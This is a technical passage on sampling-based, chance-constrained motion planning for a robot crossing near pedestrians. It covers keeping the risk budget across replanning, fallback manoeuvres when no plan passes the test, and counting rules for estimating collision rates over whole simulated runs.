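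When other agents are moving, a new prediction of their motion can rule out a plan that an earlier prediction allowed. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, keep the problem feasible by applying only the least restrictive of all the prediction regions calculated so far. Every plan extends to the end of the mission, so the horizon shrinks as the mission progresses.

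Wang and Gros also plan to the end of the mission, but they limit the risk of the mission directly. They prove that if the robot keeps its plan, the remaining risk stays the same on average, although it can rise sharply in a particular run. Suppose a crossing starts with a 5% risk, all of it after the first three seconds. In 90% of runs, the pedestrian keeps walking during those three seconds, and the remaining risk falls to 1%. In the other 10%, the pedestrian slows down, and the remaining risk rises to 41%. The average is still 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. A robot required to keep the remaining risk at or below 5% at every moment might find no valid plan in a tenth of its runs, even though its original plan met the limit.

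Their controller therefore compares each new plan with the rest of the old one, starting from the current state. The new plan's success probability must be at least γ times that of the old plan, where γ is slightly below 1. The old plan always satisfies this condition, so the controller has a valid choice at every update. In their example, the first plan had a success probability of at least 98% and the controller updated it ten times with γ = 0.99, which guarantees a mission success rate of at least 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 88.6%. Of 100,000 simulated missions of a linear system, 99.88% succeeded. Wang and Gros attribute the difference to their cautious scenario method.

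Applying this to the footpath robot would be difficult. If the first plan has a 2% risk and the risk of the whole crossing, with 99 updates, must stay within 5%, each update could reduce the success probability by only about 0.03%. A hundred samples can't detect such a small change. The guarantee would also let the robot continue with a 41% risk after the pedestrian slows down, because the average already includes such runs. A designer should require the robot to look for a safer plan at that point.

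### When no plan passes

The fallback needs as much attention as the planner, because the robot may use it often. If the robot's only good plan has a 2% risk, a test with N = 100 and k = 1 rejects that plan in 60% of cycles, and the chance that it rejects the plan in all of five given consecutive cycles is 7.6%. Braking after every rejection would make the robot jerk along the footpath.

If there is time, a robot can optimise again on a new draw of samples. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) calculates how many such attempts a designer should allow for, but only for convex problems. A robot with little time left can test the rest of its previous plan, then a plan that slows down, then one that stops, all on the same fresh samples and with β/3 for each test.

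The planner can also prepare a stop in advance by accepting only plans that leave room to stop after the first segment, and testing the stopping manoeuvre in the same cycle. The robot then always has a manoeuvre that was acceptable a tenth of a second ago, though a sudden turn by the pedestrian can still make that manoeuvre unsafe.

If every option fails, the planner should drop travel time from its objective and choose the option with the lowest estimated risk or the least severe expected collision. Standing still is not always the safest choice, since it can be dangerous in the path of a cyclist. Brudermüller and colleagues suggest a similar change of objective after a violation has occurred, but leave it to future work.

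### Testing a planner over whole runs

The collision rate of a run depends on the planner, the fallback, the computing delay and the way people react, so a designer has to measure it on complete runs. The following procedure uses simulation, but its counting rules also apply to trials with a real robot.

1. **Define a run and a failure.** Fix the starting conditions, the time limit and what counts as a collision before testing. Include collisions during a fallback manoeuvre, and record runs that never reach the goal separately.
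2. **Choose a limit per run and the number of runs.** The binomial sample sizes for a fixed plan apply here, with runs in place of trajectory samples. To show a collision rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the designer needs 299 runs without a collision or 913 runs with at most four.
3. **Move the pedestrians with a different model from the planner's.** Serfling and colleagues did this. Their planner predicted that people would walk towards waypoints at a constant speed, while the simulated people followed a social force model, in which they also react to one another and to the robot. Recorded walks are another option, but recorded people don't react.
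4. **Tune on one set of runs and test on another.** Try several values of η, N and the replanning rate, choose the best combination, then freeze it and test it on new runs. Choosing the best of ten settings and reporting its collision rate from the same runs would repeat the selection bias of an optimised plan.
5. **Count runs, and include all of them.** Successive time steps are correlated, so 1,000 steps from ten runs are much weaker evidence than 1,000 runs. Serfling and colleagues averaged their collision rates over successful runs only, which can hide what happened in the others.
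6. **Report difficult conditions separately.** A low average can conceal a high collision rate in dense crowds or near a school, and each condition needs enough runs for its own bound.
7. **Compare the predicted and observed collision rates.** In each cycle, use fresh samples to estimate the collision risk of the segment that the robot is about to drive, and add up these estimates until the run ends or the robot collides. If the prediction model is correct, the average total over many runs equals the share of runs with a collision. The estimate for a single segment can be very rough, because the errors average out over thousands of cycles. If the average total is 0.2% but 8 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a correct model would produce 8 or more collisions only about once in 900 such tests. The designer should then correct the prediction model before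 drawing more samples.
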